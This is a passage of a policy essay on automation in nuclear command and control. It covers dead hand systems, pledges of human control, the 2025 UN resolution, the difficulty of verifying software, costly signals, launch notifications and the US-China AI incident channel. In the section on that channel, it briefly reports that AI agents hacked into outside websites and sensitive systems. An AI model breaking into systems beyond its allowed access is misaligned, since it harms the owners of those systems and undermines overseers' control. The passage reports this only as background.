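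Reiter's finding is a good reason to doubt that fear of a rival's automation would lead directly to a first strike. In the game by Schneider and colleagues, the teams that had only a weakness also held back. But Reiter's finding has little bearing on a strike that hits the wrong radar, a machine that fires by mistake, or an accident during a tense alert, because none of these requires a leader to choose pre-emption.

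Overestimating a rival's recklessness may also make a government more careful. In the strike example, the worrier's government left the radar alone, and the British MPs were less willing to cross Russia's line when the threat was automated. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that leaders who see automation as unpredictable may avoid brinkmanship, while those who think it safer than it is may take risks they do not understand. Underestimating a rival's recklessness therefore seems more dangerous than overestimating it once a government is considering a strike.

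A government that cancels a strike because it fears an automatic response may still raise its alert level and start building an automatic system of its own. Not knowing about a rival's system can prevent this reaction. American officials who had never heard of Perimeter in the 1980s, for example, had no reason to copy it.

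## What pledges, dialogue and verification can correct

New information can correct a misjudgment about a rival's automation only if a state that had accepted the risk would be less likely to provide it than a state that had refused. Promises are weak evidence because a state that has automated can easily make them too. Suppose a government without an automatic launch system would promise human control 90 per cent of the time, and a government with one would do so 80 per cent of the time. A worried observer who put the chance that the rival has automated at 40 per cent would lower it to about 37 per cent after the promise, and a sceptical observer who started at 10 per cent would lower it to about 9.

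A more exact promise could be more effective. If a government declares that no machine will ever pass launch authority to an officer, a defector could later reveal that such a machine exists. A government that has one might therefore prefer a vaguer promise.

### What governments have promised

The most detailed pledge is still the American one of 2022, to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The Biden administration repeated it in October 2024 in a framework on AI and national security, according to the Arms Control Association. Britain and France accepted nearly the same wording in a joint paper with the United States, though Shanahan points out that the three governments did not mention AI in it.

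Washington also drafted a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons for its Political Declaration on military AI, but Shanahan found that the final version, which sixty countries have endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the Arms Control Association still described the declaration as recommending a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. A foreign analyst who made the same mistake would wrongly believe that sixty countries had committed in the declaration to human control of nuclear weapons.

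Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), but describe progress since then as "modest". The agreement is weak evidence about China because it rules out only a fully automatic launch, which few outsiders thought China had. India gave a similar assurance in October 2026, when the member of parliament Manish Tewari told a UN committee that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

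American law gives some further assurance that humans will control nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress endorsed human control as a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban on automated launch. A bill from April 2023 would have denied funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control", but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Depp and Scharre note in War on the Rocks that Congress set a precedent in the 1980s, when it required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before strategic missile defences could fire.

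One argument for a law limiting automation is that a later administration more willing to take risks could not drop it alone. For the same reason, a rival could treat a law as stronger evidence than a speech, since a government that planned to automate would resist being bound. A suspicious rival could still wonder whether secret programmes comply with the law. The phrase "an appropriate level of authority" is also ambiguous, since it might mean a president or a lieutenant.

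### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to tell other governments about them voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security".

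The United Nations vote on the resolution was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, which is not binding.

It would be a mistake to conclude that these governments reject human control. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, collected the reasons:

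- Russia thought it premature to debate the matter in the Assembly before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves.
- Britain, France and the United States objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar.
- Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover more of the risks, and said it ignored how differently nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and disclose information about them.

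Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation made a harsher remark, about an unwelcome "global governance regime", regarding a companion resolution on military AI in general, which was put to a different vote.

The reasons states gave for their votes are more informative than the votes. Three Western governments said openly that they want to be able to use AI in nuclear command, which their 2022 paper might not have led readers to expect. The votes are almost useless for judging what a state has built, because a state with a dead hand system and a state without one could both have voted no.

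The five recognised nuclear powers had another chance to explain themselves at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conference ended in May without consensus, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed.

Russia took no part in the joint statements of 2022 and 2024, but on 19 November 2026 Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with their peace declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The talks would be the kind of forum that Russia said in 2025 it wanted. Russia's objection to the UN resolution will look sincere if its officials discuss automation there, and more like an excuse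 if they avoid the subject.

### What "human control" leaves open

Shanahan explains that American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision, so either country could automate much of the other four functions without violating it.

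Even the broader American promise leaves much undecided. Depp and Scharre asked in War on the Rocks whether it covers only the steps immediately around the president or also those further down the chain of command, before and after the decision. They also asked how software should word its reports. Even with a human in the loop, a program that detects a missile being fueled could report either "fueling" or "preparing to launch". The first label might lead an analyst to look for more information, while the second already contains a judgement about the enemy's intentions.

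Depp and Scharre also ask how much work the human has to do. A government could station an officer beside the machine as a last safeguard, or have officers analyse the data and draw up the options themselves. Depp and Scharre doubt that the first arrangement would work, because people who have watched a machine passively for hours are bad at noticing a fault and suddenly taking over.

A system like Perimeter, which leaves the last step to duty officers, would be compatible with some of the pledges. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because none of these governments has said how it would classify such a system.

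| Promise | What people must control | Would a dead hand system with duty officers comply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision | Apparently not, as Depp and Scharre read it |
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | The same actions for "sovereign decisions" | Unclear, since sensors would inform the officers |
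| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | The weapons, through "human political control" | Probably not, since the officers are not politicians |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Probably, if the officers may refuse |
| India, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Probably, if the officers may refuse |

Two governments could sign the same pledge while one of them ran a system the other would consider reckless. Signing might even deepen the misjudgment, because the more cautious government could take the other's signature as proof that they shared the same standards. Depp and Scharre want the United States to reject dead hand systems by name, which would remove much of this doubt about American policy. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, complains more generally that nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what human control means and have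 no way to hold one another to it.

Leaders may also not know how much their own decisions depend on AI. Shanahan worries less about the launch order than about intelligence reports and conventional sensors that indirectly shape what a president believes. He wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Without such a rule, a president could promise human control while unaware that a language model had written part of a briefing, so even a sincere promise would not tell a rival how much AI influences the president's decisions.

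### Why inspectors cannot simply check the software

Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors visited bases and counted missiles and warheads. Software is much harder to inspect. If a government agreed to let foreigners check its launch program, engineers could compute a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint of the file, and deposit it with the inspectors. The program's hash would no longer match the deposited one if anyone later changed even one character.

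The method would show that a file had stayed the same without revealing its contents, which governments are unwilling to share. But it would not show what the program does, whether the launch equipment actually runs it, or whether another program is installed in another bunker. Even full access to a trained model might not be enough, because nobody can reliably predict from its billions of numerical settings how it would behave in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

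Suppose a country has 20 possible command sites and inspectors may visit four of them at random. If one site hides an automatic trigger that the inspectors would certainly recognise, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. Finding nothing would lower a worried rival's estimate of the chance that a trigger exists from 40 per cent to about 35.

The Arms Control Association recommends that nuclear powers separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise launches, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. This separation is easier to check than software, because an inspector could find a cable between two rooms more easily than a suspicious line of code. The inspector still couldn't rule out a radio link or a second warning centre elsewhere, but a state would have to build and hide equipment to cheat.

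### What states can show instead

A government can also make itself believable by doing something that a reckless state would have to give up a lot to imitate. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applies this idea of costly signals to AI policy. For example, a nuclear-armed state might store its warheads apart from its missiles. A state that relied on a machine to fire within minutes would lose most of the machine's value if it did the same.

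Suppose 60 per cent of states without an automatic trigger would be willing to store warheads separately, but only 10 per cent of states with one. Seeing a state do so would then lower a worried rival's estimate that it has a trigger from 40 per cent to 10, a far larger change than a promise produces. But an insecure state without a trigger may also refuse, because separated warheads take longer to use and might not survive an attack. The states whose automation worries outsiders most are therefore among the least able to send this signal safely.

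Joint exercises can reveal how crews behave. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers sat together at an air force base in Colorado and watched missile-warning data, because both governments feared that the date change to 2000 might make computers raise false alarms. Each side could see how the other reacted to a report, which it could not have learned from statements of doctrine. But officers who know that foreigners are watching may question automated warnings that they would accept in their own bunker.

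Explaining doctrine is useful when two sides use the same word differently. The five recognised nuclear powers have already published a joint glossary of nuclear terms, coordinated by China. An entry on "human control" that specified which steps people must carry out, and whether an officer may refuse, would make states' promises easier to compare. It would make some misunderstandings less likely, though states could still lie.

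Expert dialogue can bring out details that diplomats do not know or may not discuss. Hines learned about Dead Hand in 1992 because a retired general was willing to explain it, although another Soviet expert soon contradicted the general. Shanahan recommends talks among unofficial experts (Track 2), officials and experts together (Track 1.5) and officials alone (Track 1). The most useful participants for judging automation would probably be people who have trained launch crews or maintained the equipment, but these are the people governments are least willing to send.

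The United States suspended official talks with Russia on strategic stability after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Arms Control Association wanted the United States to resume them and hold similar talks with China, partly so that each side could correct the other's misconceptions about AI. Such corrections matter most between hostile governments, which are also the most likely to break off talks.

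Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating close to each other, and the two navies met regularly to discuss violations. It concerned visible behaviour, so neither navy had to open its computers to the other. The new agreement would be a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. It could also deal with visible behaviour, such as a drone straying, but it would reveal little about a launch system that nobody had yet seen in action.

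### Warnings that must reach the right people

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, its path looked like that of a missile launched from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to explode at high altitude and blind the radars before a larger attack. The warning went up the chain of command to President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket came down near Svalbard, far from any Russian target.

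Norway had told Russia and other governments about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to firing, and Yeltsin may have exaggerated for effect. Even so, the case shows that any attempt to reassure a rival can fail without the sender realizing it, because the information may not reach the people who most need it.

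A warning computer might help by checking within seconds whether a new track matches an announced launch, if somebody has entered that launch in its list. But an attacker who knew about the list could announce a harmless test and then fire an armed missile along the same path, so officers would still have reason to check any match.

Governments have tried to make such notices routine. A 1988 agreement obliges the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches. In 2000 they agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data, but they never opened it. India and Pakistan have exchanged notices of ballistic missile tests since 2005. Their agreement does not cover cruise missiles like the one India fired by mistake in 2022, and no government can give advance notice of an accidental launch.

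After an accidental launch, a government needs to tell the other side quickly and be believed. In the earlier example, an observer who thought the rival very careful put the chance that a single missile was deliberate at 91 per cent. Suppose the rival sends a message calling it an accident. If governments would send such a message after 90 per cent of real accidents, and as a trick after 30 per cent of deliberate launches, the observer's estimate falls only to about 77 per cent. If the message contained details that only 3 per cent of attackers could fake, such as a flight path that the observer's own radar confirmed, the estimate would fall to 25 per cent. A telephone line alone does not provide such details, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what information to send.

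### The American-Chinese channel

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November. They did not sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Much of the concern behind the channel was about runaway software, after OpenAI's agents had hacked into outside websites, and nuclear launch systems were not the channel's main subject.

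US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the two governments had defined an "incident". Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, thought a hotline would be a step forward, but found it unclear how either government would convince the other, after AI agents had broken into sensitive systems, that no deliberate attack was under way.

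Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Washington had not yet published its own account of the meeting when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. China's state news agency used a broader and vaguer phrase, quoting Xi as wanting AI to remain "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Because these accounts differ, the two governments could later disagree about what they had promised.

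By late November there was no public sign that the incident channel was working, or that the AI dialogue had held a separate session. Military contacts had advanced somewhat further. In the September agreement, the two countries also promised to speed up work on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss that work. Later that month, officers from the two navies reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

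China suspended its existing military hotline with the United States in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The two countries restored it in November 2023 but have used it little since, as UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* recounts. If a government suspends a hotline in protest, its rival may lose the line just as a crisis begins. An agreement to keep the AI channel open during political disputes would therefore be more useful than a faster connection.

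### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Governments have serious reasons to hide how their nuclear command works. An enemy who knew which bunkers and antennas carried the launch order would know what to destroy, and a state with only a few of them would be the most vulnerable. China has long argued that a country with a smaller arsenal cannot safely be as open as the United States, and that being clear about intentions matters more than publishing the number of weapons.

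Ambiguity about automation can also deter. An enemy that cannot tell whether retaliation would follow the death of the leadership may decide not to attack it. If a government convinced everyone that only its president could order a launch, killing the president might look more attractive. Reassurance about automation can therefore make a decapitation strike more tempting, and a state that already fears one will be reluctant to give that reassurance.

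But ambiguity deters only those who suspect that a machine exists. In the earlier example of a red line guarded by a machine, the government advised by a sceptic crossed the line, while the one advised by a worrier stayed back. A state that hides its system cannot choose which of them advises its rival. Secrecy may also lead a fearful rival to imagine a system worse than the real one and copy what it imagines.

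Britain has partly solved the problem of showing rivals how it would retaliate without exposing its forces. The public knows that the prime minister writes letters to submarine commanders, but the contents are secret. An enemy can therefore infer that destroying London might not prevent retaliation, and that a person would carry it out, without learning where the submarines are. A state with vulnerable launchers could not simply copy this arrangement.

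Such a state could still disclose its rules without disclosing locations. It could say which steps need a person, how senior that person must be, and whether the system is switched on in peacetime. Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. He does not explain who could audit a secret command system and be trusted by both its owner and its rivals. A government might prefer to explain its rules to a rival in private, which would expose less but also commit the government less, because nobody at home would know if it broke its word.

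A cautious state can calm a rival's exaggerated fears by disclosing what it has automated, if it can overcome its habit of secrecy. A state with a dead hand would frighten its rivals by announcing it, and might prompt them to build their own or look for ways to disable it. The announcement would still reduce the chance that someone triggers the system unknowingly. Disclosing a dead hand therefore seems most valuable shortly before a war, when a rival is choosing targets and has no time to build its own. But that is also when the rival will find it hardest to tell the announcement from a bluff.

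### Remedies that work without trust

Some measures make a misjudgment less dangerous even if nobody corrects it. A state can take most of them alone, and they work even if its rival does not believe what it says.

If the second-strike hypothesis is right, a state whose nuclear forces would survive an attack has less reason to accept risky automation. Outsiders can also use these forces to judge how much risk the state is likely to accept, because submarines and mobile launchers are easier to observe than software. That judgment can be wrong. The Soviet Union built Perimeter even though it had a large submarine fleet, probably because it feared for its leaders as well as its missiles. Survivable forces are also slow and expensive to build, and a rival may mistake the build-up for preparation to attack.

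More time to decide gives a government a chance to discover its mistake. It could gain that time by giving up plans for prompt retaliation, as Kimball recommends, or by keeping its missiles at lower readiness, as India has urged in a UN resolution since 1998. A half-hour delay would have been enough to recognise the Norwegian rocket, but not after India's missile accident, which Delhi took two days to explain. Critics of lower readiness point out that two states might race to raise it again in a crisis, and each could read the other's haste as preparation for a first strike.

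Independent sensors reduce the chance that a false alarm starts the process. The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree also makes missing a real attack more likely, and an insecure state may refuse to accept that risk. A third sensor would ease this problem. The table uses the same invented error rates as before and assumes that the sensors fail independently.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks |
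| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1 day in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 day in 10,000 | About 10 in 100 |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | About 3 days in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 in 100 |

With three sensors, the state would have fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than with one. It would therefore have less need to act on a doubtful warning, whatever its rival believed about its command system. The gain would shrink if the sensors shared software or training data, and few nuclear-armed states can afford three separate networks.

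A state that refrains from striking command systems also protects itself. In the earlier radar example, the sceptic's government attacked because it underestimated the chance of an automatic response. If it had followed a fixed rule against attacking radars that might serve nuclear forces, it would not have attacked, whatever its estimate. The rule has a military drawback, because the radar could also help the enemy shoot down the attacker's aircraft. The government would also need to know which radars are shared, and that information is often secret.

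India and Pakistan have a limited precedent in their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, even in years of open hostility. The agreement does not cover military headquarters, and in May 2025 Indian missiles reportedly hit an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Adding command posts to the lists would help each side avoid hitting them, but it would also reveal targets for a first strike. A promise to spare the other's capital and a few named radars would reveal much less, since both governments already know where those are.
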